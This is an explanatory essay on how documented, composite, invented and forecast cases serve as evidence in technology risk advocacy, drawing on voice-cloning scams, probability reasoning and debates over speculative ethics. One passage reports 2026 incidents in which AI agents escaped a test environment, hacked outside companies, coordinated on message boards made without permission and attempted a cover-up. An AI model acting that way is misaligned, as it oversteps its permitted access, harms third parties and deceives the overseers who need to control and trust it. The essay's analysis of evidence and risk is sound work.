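# Composite and Fictional Scenarios as Evidence in Technology Risk Advocacy

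## Documented, composite and invented cases

Technology risk advocacy tries to persuade the public, companies or governments that a technology is dangerous enough to need action. Much of it relies on stories. Some report real events, but many are composite or invented. A computer-security company may merge several break-ins into one, a charity may make up a victim, a film-maker may show a machine turning on its operators, and a group of AI researchers may write a history of future years. These stories appear alongside real ones in public warnings, staff training and newspaper articles, and readers often have trouble telling them apart.

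Defenders of composite and invented cases argue that some dangers leave no public record, because the victims want privacy or because the harm lies in the future, and that statistics alone rarely move people. Critics answer that an invented disaster can frighten people as much as a real one while proving much less, and that people tend to repeat illustrations later as fact. The argument recurs in cybersecurity and in AI risk, the possibility that AI systems will do serious harm through misuse or by escaping human control.

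Stories fall into seven kinds, depending on whether the events happened and what the teller lets the audience know about that. What the audience is led to believe can change even when the words stay the same. For example, a made-up kidnapping story in a safety leaflet may be posted online, word for word, as a personal memory. A label is any notice telling the audience that a story is factual, composite or invented.

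| Kind | Did the events happen? | What the teller lets the audience know |
|---|---|---|
| Documented case | Yes, as described, and a record exists to check them against | That they happened |
| Disguised case | Yes, but with identifying details changed | That the event is real and, from a careful teller, that some details are not |
| Composite | In parts, to several people, never as one sequence | Sometimes that it merges several cases, sometimes nothing |
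| Invented case | No | Sometimes a label, sometimes only a cue such as "imagine" |
| Forecast scenario | Not yet, and perhaps never | That it is a serious possibility, sometimes with a probability |
| Staged test | The reactions did; the situation was made up | The people inside may not know; readers of the results do |
| Fake story | No | That they did |

### One phone call, told seven ways

In a voice-cloning scam, a parent might answer the phone, hear a son or daughter crying, and then hear a stranger demand a ransom. The child is safe, and the voice is a clone, which software generates from a recording of the real speaker. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a *Fortune* article, cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough for an 85% match.

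A documented case is an event that happened as described and that anyone can check against a record. For example, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a call on 17 July 2026 that displayed their daughter's name and number. A voice like the daughter's said that someone had kidnapped her at gunpoint, and a second voice asked for money. Police found the daughter in Jefferson City, unaware of the call, and nobody reported a payment or an arrest. *Incident 1615* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, links to the sheriff's office's statement and a local news report. A reader can compare the dates and places in the two and ask the sheriff's office for its file.

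Some cases are documented only in part. Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, lost money in a fake kidnapping call on 14 May 2026 and later gave testimony to the US Senate's committee on aging. Del Mastro (2026), in *The Worst Day of My Life*, gives the minute the phone rang, the caller's number, the shops from which she and her husband sent money to Mexico, and four payments of $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200. She writes "IT WAS HER VOICE" but never mentions AI. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that Del Mastro now suspects an AI-generated hoax, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* qualifies the claim with "reportedly". OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary in its monitor of AI incidents, states the cloning as fact, as does Arshad's headline. The call and the loss are well documented, but the cloning is inferred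 from how the voice sounded. The evidence for an earlier ransom call, to a mother named DeStefano, has the same gap. She believed that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice, but according to a news account in the AI Incident Database, police had not verified this.

Police also leave names out, which is different from changing them. The City of Lawrence, Kansas, newsletter item *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) describes a woman who told emergency dispatchers that a man had a gun to her mother's head. She had seen her mother's number on the phone and heard her voice in the background. Officers traced the mother's phone to a moving car and made a high-risk stop, in which they draw their weapons and handcuff the occupants. The mother was driving a man she knew to pick up his car. The item names nobody, but it gives a town and a month, which a reader could use to ask the police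 for the dispatch log.

A disguised case changes the details of a real event. Del Mastro's call, for example, might become the story of "Carol", a dental receptionist in Oregon who lost $9,000 to a man claiming to hold her son. Security companies disguise their clients' cases in this way. Verizon's *Data Breach Digest* describes break-ins that the telecoms company's investigators worked on, and it acknowledges "some creative license" in changing names, places, the number of stolen records and the sums lost. Outsiders can check little of this, because Verizon is the only source for the underlying events and the changed details include the figures that an insurer or a regulator would want.

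A composite is one story assembled from parts of several real events or people. Suppose an advocate has three complaints and one page, and combines them into a single story. A mother's phone shows her daughter's name, and she hears the daughter sobbing, then a man who says he works for a drug cartel. She spends five hours going from shop to shop wiring money to Mexico, then collapses in a supermarket and spends eleven days in hospital. The name on the phone comes from Boone County, and the cartel and the wire transfers come from Martinez. The collapse comes from Kentucky, where the radio station WEKU (2024) reported that a woman apparently had a heart attack in a Kroger store after what a detective believed was a kidnapping scam using an AI-made voice.

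Composites are an accepted method in social science. Willis (2018), in *The use of composite narratives to present interview findings*, combined interviews with fourteen British Members of Parliament into four stories about how politicians think about climate change. The guidebook *Six Steps for Constructing Composite Narratives* comes with audit trails that trace each finished story back to the raw interviews. Without such a trail, readers must rely entirely on the researcher for accuracy, which Willis considers the method's main limitation.

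An invented case is a story about events that never happened, told to illustrate a point. FTC (2023), from the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud, contains a typical one. It opens "You get a call" and describes a grandson who has wrecked a car, landed in jail and needs money. The story isn't labelled as invented, but the second person helps show that it is, since nobody takes "you" for a particular victim. Other writers omit even that cue. Maria Singh, writing for the security-training organisation SANS, describes Margaret, a retired teacher who wired money after a call that seemed to come from her grandson Jacob and learned the truth from Jacob's mother. Singh mentions Margaret's suburban home and morning coffee but gives no surname, town or date, and does not say whether she is real. Margaret could be a disguised victim, a composite or pure invention, and readers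 cannot find out which. Readers can still check the mechanism in an invented case, including whether cloning software exists, whether callers can fake a number and whether a bank could recall the money.

Fictional films also count as invented cases, even when real events inspired them. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American awareness group, uses the film *Thelma* to warn older people about scam calls. Its heroine hears her grandson's cloned voice asking for $10,000 for bail. A real scam targeting the film-maker's grandmother inspired the plot, but the audience sees a fictional version.

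A forecast scenario is an invented account of the future that its authors offer as a serious possibility, sometimes with probabilities. A forecast based on the ransom call might be that by 2029 software places the calls, handles both sides of the conversation and adjusts the threat to the parent's replies, with a 40% chance that losses in the United States pass $1 billion that year. (Both numbers are made up for the example.) *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), from the security vendor Trend Micro, is similar but gives no dates or odds. It asks readers to imagine a call from what sounds like a government AI assistant, in their own dialect, about a benefit they have applied for. Readers cannot check a forecast scenario against a record when it is published, but they can examine its assumptions and, if it gives a date and a measurable outcome, score it later.

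A staged test is a real experiment in which a person or an AI system is put into an invented situation. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other received the scam call, which seemed to come from a trusted number. The familiar voice was highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. The group is too small to yield a success rate, but the reactions were real, and another team could repeat the procedure. Larger tests are possible when the voice is a stranger's. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten telephone-scam experiments in one working week on 3,000 university members who had no warning. In a study like this, the people who answer the phone don't know that the scam is an experiment, but readers of the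 paper do.

A fake story is an invented story that was at some point presented as true, such as a parent's tearful post about a ransom call that never came. It remains a fake story after its maker confesses. BGR's *Viral Video Of TikToker Using AI To Catch Cheating Boyfriend* describes a similar case. Mia Dio, a TikTok performer, filmed herself cloning her boyfriend's voice and using it to trick his friend into confirming that he had kissed someone else. The clip drew more than 2.7 million views. Dio later explained that both men were in on the prank, that news of "that AI kidnapping scam" had helped to inspire it, and that she was surprised by how many people believed it. The voice clone was real, made with a commercial tool for under $5. Unlike a staged test, which fools the person on the phone but not the public, Dio's video fooled viewers while the friend on the phone knew about the prank.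 Before she confessed, viewers could have confirmed only that the software worked.

### Who tells them, and why

Government agencies, including the FTC, tell such stories in consumer warnings. Security researchers stage them, and security vendors publish them as disguised cases and customer advice. Campaign groups build appeals around them. AI safety writers, who study how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, rely heavily on forecast scenarios and staged tests. These groups give three main reasons for using such stories.

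One reason to alter or combine real cases is privacy. Verizon altered its cases to protect the companies that had suffered the break-ins, and Willis valued composites partly because they gave anonymity to politicians speaking about private deliberations. Fraud victims may be ashamed to be identified, and companies may fear losing their customers' trust.

Writers also use composite or invented cases because few real ones have been recorded. In its *Explainer* (2024), National Australia Bank listed cloned-voice calls among the top scams to watch for that year, though it acknowledged that no customer had reported one. It knew of cases in Britain and the United States and thought their arrival in Australia was "just a matter of time". The Australian consumer group CHOICE found that the government's anti-scam centre had received fewer than five reports since 2022 in which staff suspected a cloned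 voice or video. AI safety writers face a more basic shortage, because many of the systems that worry them do not exist yet.

The third is vividness. A warning that criminals can imitate voices is abstract. The Akancha Srivastava Foundation, which campaigns on online safety, instead begins with a mother who hears her child crying, before revealing that the voice is fake.

### Two hard cases

No record matches the composite mother above, although every sentence about her is true of someone. A writer could defend her on the ground that phones do display the daughter's name, parents do spend five hours wiring money, and a woman did end up in hospital. But the Boone County resident, who saw the daughter's name on the phone, reported no payment, and Del Mastro, who paid, did not end up in hospital. Combining the harms creates a person worse off than either of them and suggests that these harms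 occur together.

How much that matters depends on what the audience takes from the story. It gives no false idea of what can happen in these calls, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how bad a call usually is or what a typical victim goes through, and checking each sentence separately would not reveal why. The first question in sorting cases must therefore be whether the whole sequence of events happened to these people in this order, which it did not in the mother's case.

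The Kentucky woman's case poses the opposite problem. Her collapse happened, but it misleads when told alone as an example of what voice cloning does. A reporter, a detective and a hospital stay support the account, though the detective only believed that AI played a part. Hardly any such calls on record end that way, and even the ordinary kind, in which the parent pays, are a small part of recorded fraud. The FBI's complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364, about 2%, referred to AI, according to the trade site PPC Land. AI-linked losses came to $893 million. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, "distress scams", the calls in which a relative seems to be in trouble, accounted for a little over $5 million of that, equal to roughly 930 losses the size of Del Mastro's.

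Those figures are a minimum, because many victims never file a complaint or never learn that the voice was synthetic. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes the FBI's warning that its AI numbers may be too low. In a Gallup survey that Arshad cites, 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, several times the FBI's proportion, though the two count different things. Even if the true figures were much higher, the heart attack would still be an outlier.

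Neither sorting question catches this, since the audience knows the events happened but not how the teller chose the story. In another edition of the *Data Breach Digest*, Verizon explained that it picked twelve of its eighteen disguised cases because they were common and six because they were severe. Readers of that edition cannot check any names, but they know which cases to expect and which to treat as extremes. Someone who hears only about the woman in the Kroger store can check the facts but cannot tell whether her case is common or extreme.

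## What an invented story can be evidence for

Even if the Kentucky woman's collapse was extreme, it shows that a fake kidnapping call can put the victim in hospital, because one apparently did. The same collapse in a novel would not show this, since novelists can make up whatever they like. Some invented stories do provide evidence, because their authors seriously tried to work out how a harm could happen and might have failed. The likelihood ratio, a tool from statistics, measures how strong that evidence is.

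### How far a story should move a reader

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A reader starts with a credence, meaning a degree of belief written as a probability, converts it to odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

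A reader might give 10% credence to the claim that within five years software will run ransom calls from start to finish with no human involved, and then watch a thriller about such software. The events in the thriller never happened, so the only evidence is that a screenwriter wrote them. Screenwriters like frightening machines, and this one would have written the same plot even if the software were never going to work. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reader's credence stays at 10%.

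Suppose a team of engineers spends a month trying to work out how such software could function. If the risk is real, they have an 80% chance of finding a coherent mechanism. If it isn't, they still have a 40% chance, because clever people can find plausible routes to things that never happen. Success is twice as likely when the risk is real, so if the team succeeds, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9 and the credence rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%.

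The engineers might write up their result as a story that reads much like the thriller, but it deserves more weight because they could have failed to find a mechanism. Failure has a 20% chance if the risk is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of one third, and it would have cut the reader's credence to about 3.6%. If the engineers were certain to produce a mechanism whether or not the risk was real, the ratio for their story would be 1, as it was for the screenwriter's.

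Repeating a story adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten teams found a mechanism independently and each finding doubled the odds, a 10% probability would rise to about 99%. If nine of the ten copied the first, it would rise only to 18%. Films and warnings about technology borrow heavily from one another, so many similar stories may amount to only one piece of evidence.

A documented case supports the claim that something could happen far more strongly than an invented story does. One sound record is enough, because anything that has happened is possible. But the record may be sound on some points and weak on others. In Deborah Del Mastro's case, it is good evidence that money was lost and much poorer evidence that the voice was cloned.

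### Explaining how something could happen

Philosophers call an account like the engineers' a how-possibly explanation. It shows how something could happen without showing that it did happen that way. The philosopher of history William Dray introduced the idea in 1957 with a baseball example. A radio commentator reports that a fielder has caught a ball heading for a spot high up on the fence, and listeners who know the fence can't see how he reached it. Learning that there was a ladder removes their reason for thinking the catch impossible.

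In a well-known study of housing segregation from around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling moved two kinds of counter around a board under a mild rule, such as moving a counter if fewer than about a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. Sharply divided neighbourhoods formed, which showed that segregation could arise without strong prejudice. Finding out whether it arose that way in Chicago would require the city's records.

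An invented case about a technology can serve as evidence if a reader can check each step and the steps fit together. Films usually leave out the step that is hardest to explain.

A single possible case can also refute a universal rule, whether or not it ever happened. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) gives an example from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns a six-year-old cousin for money. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning and stands by. Rachels judged the two equally wicked and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. His argument does not depend on whether Smith or Jones existed. Similarly, if a bank claims its voice check will stop every impostor, one workable invented case refutes the claim, but it does not show how many impostors will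 get through.

### What a composite keeps and what it loses

Each part of the composite mother's story happened to someone, so the story is as good evidence as the original reports that each part can happen. But it is no evidence that the parts occur together (its likelihood ratio for that claim is 1), because a writer with a file of complaints could have assembled the story whether the combination is common, rare or unheard of.

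The loss can be large. If four features each appear in one call in five, and the presence of one makes the others no more or less likely, all four appear together in 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 of calls, or one in 625. In 10,000 calls, 2,000 would have any given feature and 16 would have all four.

Independence is itself a guess, and the answer moves a long way with it.

| How the four features relate | Calls showing all four, out of 10,000 |
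|---|---|
| Independent | 16 |
| Linked: when the first is present, each of the others appears half the time | 250 |
| Always found together | 2,000 |
| Two of them rule each other out | 0 |

The second row could arise if one well-organised gang faked numbers and also preferred wire transfers. The third row gives the highest possible frequency, because a combination cannot be more common than its rarest part. All four rows are consistent with the same composite, so a reader who knows only the story cannot tell which row is correct.

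Climate scientists meet this problem in compound events, such as a drought with a heat wave or a river flood with a storm surge. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) point out in *Storylines* that such a combination can do severe damage even when neither part is very extreme, and that estimating how often the parts coincide takes long records and refined statistics. An advocate with a handful of complaints has neither, but can still count how many of the complaints show each pair of features and report the count in one sentence beside the story.

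### Yudkowsky's case against arguing from fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, nonetheless objected to using frightening robot films as evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase in its title to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

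Yudkowsky objects partly that storytellers pick events that make good stories, and borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films don't show humankind suddenly going extinct with no warning and no successor, although that may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. In Yudkowsky's view, correcting for such distortions would not be enough, because a plot has to follow one line through the future and a novelist cannot leave details such as the hero's weapon undecided. Yudkowsky parodies a story that tries to be honest about uncertainty, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

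The most original part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns how a possibility enters the discussion. Information theorists measure evidence in bits, and one bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. Yudkowsky treats the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, meaning that it is so specific that it is one of 2 to the power of 100 possibilities, or roughly a million trillion trillion. Asking "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" treats the plot as a live candidate, which should already have taken about 98 bits of evidence. That much evidence would put the odds at about 1 to 4, and a handful more bits would make the plot nearly certain. Nearly all the evidence is needed to single out the right possibility, and a discussion that starts from a film skips that step. The numbers are illustrative, but the point holds for any detailed plot.

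Yudkowsky also thinks that people who commit the fallacy treat a film as history rather than as a prediction. They say "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they might use about a war on another planet. Yudkowsky admits to doing something similar when somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that brain-computer links would not add much intelligence. He protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then noticed the absurdity: "There is no *was* of Tunç Blumenthal."

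Vinge's decision to write the character that way is a real event, though, and Yudkowsky allows it "an appropriate weight of evidence". That weight can be roughly measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier Vinge was to write a weak Blumenthal if such links add little than if they add a lot. Vinge thought hard about the future, so the ratio may differ a little from 1. But a novelist also needs characters who can get into trouble, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

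The objection applies less to writers who are trying to forecast, because they can publish several branches, attach probabilities and mark where they are guessing. *AI 2027*, which narrates an imagined AI race date by date, was published with forecasts alongside the story. Nor does the objection rule out a story told after the argument, since a scene can show what a conclusion would look like once someone has gathered the 98 bits by other means. It does apply to a story that is never backed by an argument.

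### Nordmann's "if" that turns into a "now"

Academic ethicists can take the same shortcut as film-makers. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann studied debates about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, and promises that it would extend life indefinitely or connect minds to machines. He noticed a recurring type of sentence that begins with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, dropping the "if" along the way.

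Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts today that the research will succeed is complicit in murder. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional. In terms of probability, the shortened version loses a factor:

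P(development and harm) = P(development) × P(harm if the development happens)

A vivid story mostly affects readers' estimate of the last term, the chance that the harm would follow if the development happened. If the story convinces them that this chance is 80%, and the development itself has a 10% chance, the chance of both is 8%. Readers who have forgotten the "if" will behave as though it were 80%.

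Trend lines can hide a missing factor. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and the minutes suggested that similar progress might bring it near the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no trend ran from spelling by concentrating to transmitting thoughts, because nobody had yet shown that science could locate a thought in the brain. Nordmann also separates physical possibility (no law of nature forbids a thing) from technical possibility (people can build it). Many promises about nanotechnology slid from the first to the second.

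Nordmann uses global warming as a contrast. He argues that the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it, without demanding an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann worries most that ethicists may waste their limited time on imagined futures and neglect present problems. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, give the example of nanotechnology's "grey goo", a scenario the engineer Eric Drexler sketched in 1986 in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed the world. The scenario came to dominate popular ideas of the field, and King and colleagues think it probably drew attention away from duller matters, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic.

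Their other example is hopeful. In a 1999 lecture, Francis Collins, who directed the US genome institute, described an imaginary 23-year-old in 2010 who takes a set of genetic tests and receives drugs chosen to lower the risk of heart disease. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. Because Collins had given a date, King and colleagues could mark the scenario wrong, whereas most stories about invented patients can't be checked this way.

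Judging an "if" to be incredible is also a forecast, and Nordmann made at least one poor one. Nordmann criticized a passage in which Bostrom wrote that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann was right that "nobody can rule it out" is not evidence. But Nordmann also grouped machine intelligence with immortality as something that "remains incredible", and by 2026 AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, were breaking into companies' computers.

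### Replies on behalf of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered this criticism in 2008. According to King and colleagues, she argues that some speculative possibilities may bring great harm or great good, and that people ought to find out which ones so they can avoid the harms and pursue the goods. That takes ethical analysis, so people ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities. Otherwise, Roache argues, ethicists could only respond to problems scientists had already caused, and some valuable projects would never start. Her examples include selecting embryos to avoid genetic disease and capturing carbon dioxide, both of which somebody had to imagine first.

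King and colleagues reply that those projects responded to problems that already existed. They also argue that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because showing that some possibilities deserve attention does not show which ones do. Since nobody can examine every possibility, they would rank them by moral weight and likelihood.

Roache refuses to set aside even highly unlikely scenarios. She points to a lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues answer that the suit proves only that the plaintiffs were worried. If any nonzero chance of catastrophe were enough to forbid an activity, chemists could never make a new compound, since it might conceivably destroy the ozone layer. Roache's other example is harder to dismiss. Rescuers search for a child lost in a cave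 even though they will probably not find the child alive.

Roache's argument is arithmetically sound up to a point. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain loss of a thousand people, so a low probability is no excuse for ignoring a danger. But calculating the expected toll requires a probability, and an invented story gives only the number of deaths. The cave rescuers can roughly estimate their chances because they know that a child is missing and have some idea how such searches turn out, whereas the people who sued over the collider had a story about a black hole and no comparable experience from which to judge its likelihood.

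Other writers accept speculation under certain conditions. Grunwald, who also took part in the nanotechnology debate, accepts it as part of reflection on future technologies if writers clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he denies that it is applied ethics. Racine, Martin and Chandler, in *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, ask writers to state their assumptions and check them against research in other disciplines. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that the more a writer has to guess about a technology's features, the more the results should stay theoretical. By that rule, a story about an AI system nobody has built could clarify what people value, but it could not justify a particular regulation.

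Johnson and Romanis are more generous, arguing that an imagined technology can make an existing problem easier to see. For example, writers have used the artificial placenta, a device that would carry a fetus outside the body, to show how pregnancy care already treats some women as having fewer choices than others. Johnson and Romanis still tell writers to avoid technological determinism, the assumption that a technology will arrive whatever people do. This advice is close to Nordmann's complaint.

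Nordmann also leaves room for this use. Philosophers have always drawn insight from improbable scenarios, such as Descartes's demon who deceives the senses, "but they do not take them seriously enough to believe them". The disagreement is over stories that their tellers present as foresight.

### Storylines without probabilities

Climate scientists use stories for foresight, and they have rules for it. Shepherd and colleagues define a storyline as a physically self-consistent course of past events, or of plausible future ones. They assign it no probability because climate models share some of their errors and the observational record is short, so a precise figure for a particular valley or city could mislead. Instead, they ask what would drive the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

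One of their storylines starts in the Swiss Alps, where a cold front brought heavy snow in October 2011. Two days later a warm front brought very moist air, and rain fell on the melting snow. Floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. The researchers ask how the same weather would play out in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture to the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when more of the water might run off frozen ground, though colder snow would also be harder to melt.

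*Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) puts the method into the language of conditional probability. For an event E, such as extreme rain, and weather conditions C, the storyline question compares the chance of E given C in today's climate with the chance of E given C in a climate without human influence:

conditional ratio = P(E given C, with climate change) ÷ P(E given C, without it)

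A ratio of 2 means that climate change has doubled the chance of heavy rain when those conditions occur. It doesn't measure how often they occur. If climate change also made the conditions half as common, the two effects would cancel and such storms would be as common as before. The conditions are Nordmann's "if", and the storyline method states them explicitly.

*Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* gives a reason for using storylines. Planners can ask what a particular measure, such as a higher dam, would achieve across several plausible futures, rather than what will happen. They can learn that a dam fails in every storyline without knowing how likely each one is, but they may well need probabilities to decide whether to pay for a dam that fails only in the worst one.

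Leaving out the probability also leads readers to supply their own. According to *The Scenario Culture* (2019), it can be close to meaningless to put a probability on one exact path, such as a particular course of electricity prices, because the real price will almost certainly follow none of the paths on offer. But when Britain's National Grid called its energy scenarios "equally plausible", it was in effect making a statement about probability, since the phrase implies that no scenario deserves more weight than another. Shepherd and colleagues describe a more modest solution from Switzerland's civil protection office, which prepares three storylines of rising severity for each danger and can attach statements such as that at least one similar event has happened somewhere in the world.

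Technology risk advocates can borrow only part of the climate storyline method. A climate storyline is credible because physics constrains it. Researchers can rerun a real storm in a weather model with warmer air, and the model's equations rule out most of what a novelist could invent. No comparably tested model exists for how future AI systems would behave or how people would respond to them. Security planners can come closer by starting from a documented break-in and changing a single condition, such as supposing that the backups had also failed.

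### The argument from missing cases

The most common defence of invented stories in risk advocacy can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. New risks have no recorded cases.
2. Planners who do not imagine a danger fail to prevent it.
3. Abstract argument does not prompt people to prepare.
4. Advocates therefore need stories about things that have not happened.

The premise that there are no recorded cases is false for many technology risks, including voice-cloning fraud. It seemed most plausible for AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, until the 2026 disclosures that Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an opinion column in *The Nation*. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. According to a later 91-page report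 by outside researchers, including some from the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents took part. They used message boards they had built without permission to plan the intrusion and an attempted cover-up, and left behind tens of thousands of messages.

Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta reported one. Other incidents are less settled. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry, but called their actions "benign". The researchers who found the activity described about 2,000 malicious packages and attempts to steal credentials. Researchers also allege intrusions at more than two dozen other sites, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when Futrelle wrote in September.

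Futrelle's column argues for regulation, but its central episode is a documented case that readers can check against a company's admission and the agents' own messages. An advocate who wants to show that AI agents can leave a test environment, coordinate and try to hide what they did no longer needs an invented example.

There is no recorded case of AI systems taking lasting control from people, and if such an event ended in extinction, nobody would be left to record it. For harms on that scale, evidence from a completed case would come too late to be useful. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the report, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The incident is on record, but the 50% is Cotra's judgment about a process that has never been completed. A forecast scenario can properly describe the remaining steps if readers can see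 that it starts from a real event and which steps are conjecture.

Advocates often support the second premise with the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination", as The Namibian reported at the time. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the Commission's 2004 report, lists imagination first among four kinds of failure, ahead of policy, capabilities and management. But it also records that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined".

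In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. The following year analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because they thought it was a distraction and too unrealistic.

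Clarke later testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, and probably hundreds of thousands. With that many warnings, one about suicide hijackers would probably have existed whether or not anyone was planning such an attack, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The agencies lacked a way to rank the stories they had. This is easy to miss in hindsight, because people remember the one scenario that came true and forget the rest.

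The Learjet exercise used an invented plane but produced solid evidence about the defenders. Pentagon officials said that they could send up fighters but would need the president to approve rules for using force, and that no mechanism existed for getting that approval. An exercise can expose a real weakness like this without any information about what attackers intend, which is one of the most useful things an invented case can do.

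**Abstract argument is not enough.** Shepherd and colleagues defend something like the third premise, arguing that people underrate dangers they haven't experienced, even when they have accurate figures, and that governments tend to build defences just after a disaster. New York's history with flooding fits this pattern. A 1995 report warned that a hurricane's storm surge could flood the city's transport system, and it named South Ferry, at the tip of Manhattan, as high-risk. Later studies simulated particular hypothetical storms. In 2009 the city still opened a new subway station at South Ferry, for about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded the station in 2012, and it did not return to service until 2017.

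The later New York studies were already storylines, however, and they did not persuade anyone to pay for flood protection, though they later led to a cheaper measure. Just before Sandy, transit officials who understood which tunnels would flood removed the signal equipment from them, and most of the subway was running again within a week. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that it might otherwise have taken a month. This supports a narrower premise, that a detailed scenario can improve emergency plans, but large investments usually come only after a real disaster. The researchers also credit a magazine article about a future earthquake in the Pacific Northwest with prompting federal preparations, but they note that the Japanese disaster of 2011 may have helped.

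Even if all three premises always held, they would show only that planners need to imagine unrecorded dangers in some detail. The Learjet exercise and the New York flood studies meet that need. Neither required a made-up victim, and nobody had to mistake them for real events. Needing a story also doesn't make it evidence. A scenario may be the best available way to get a city to move its signal equipment and still give planners no reason to change their estimate of how likely a hurricane is.

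The 9/11 Commission describes methods that intelligence analysts developed after Pearl Harbor for getting more out of scenarios. The methods had four elements in common: think about how a surprise attack might be launched, identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs where feasible, and prepare defences or earlier warnings. The Commission found no evidence that the agencies had regularly applied them to al Qaeda, except in analysing its efforts to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A thriller lacks the second element, a list of telltale signs. Once analysts have written down the signs they would expect to see only if a scenario were under way, the appearance or absence of each sign has its own likelihood ratio.

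## Why a detailed scenario seems more likely than it is

Planners need a starting estimate before they can adjust it in response to telltale signs, and a detailed story tends to set that estimate too high. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, because events have to match the story on one more point. But details also make a story more coherent, and people readily mistake a coherent story for a probable one.

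Under the conjunction rule, several things together can never be more probable than any one of them. The probability that a development and a harm both occur is the chance of the development times the chance of harm if it happens, a multiplication that Nordmann's shortened sentences leave out. The second factor is at most 1, so the product can't be larger than the first. Swapping the two events shows that the product can't be larger than the chance of the harm either.

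A forecaster might build the ransom-call scenario out of five steps. Software learns to run the whole call without human help, a gang gets hold of it, the gang collects voice recordings from thousands of families, banks fail to stop the payments, and losses in the United States pass $1 billion within a year. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is:

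0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3%

A sixth step at 50% would cut this to 1.6%. Even if every step were 90% likely, the five-step story would have only a 59% chance of happening. A reader who takes the steps one at a time may not notice how much the probability falls, because no single step seems far-fetched.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

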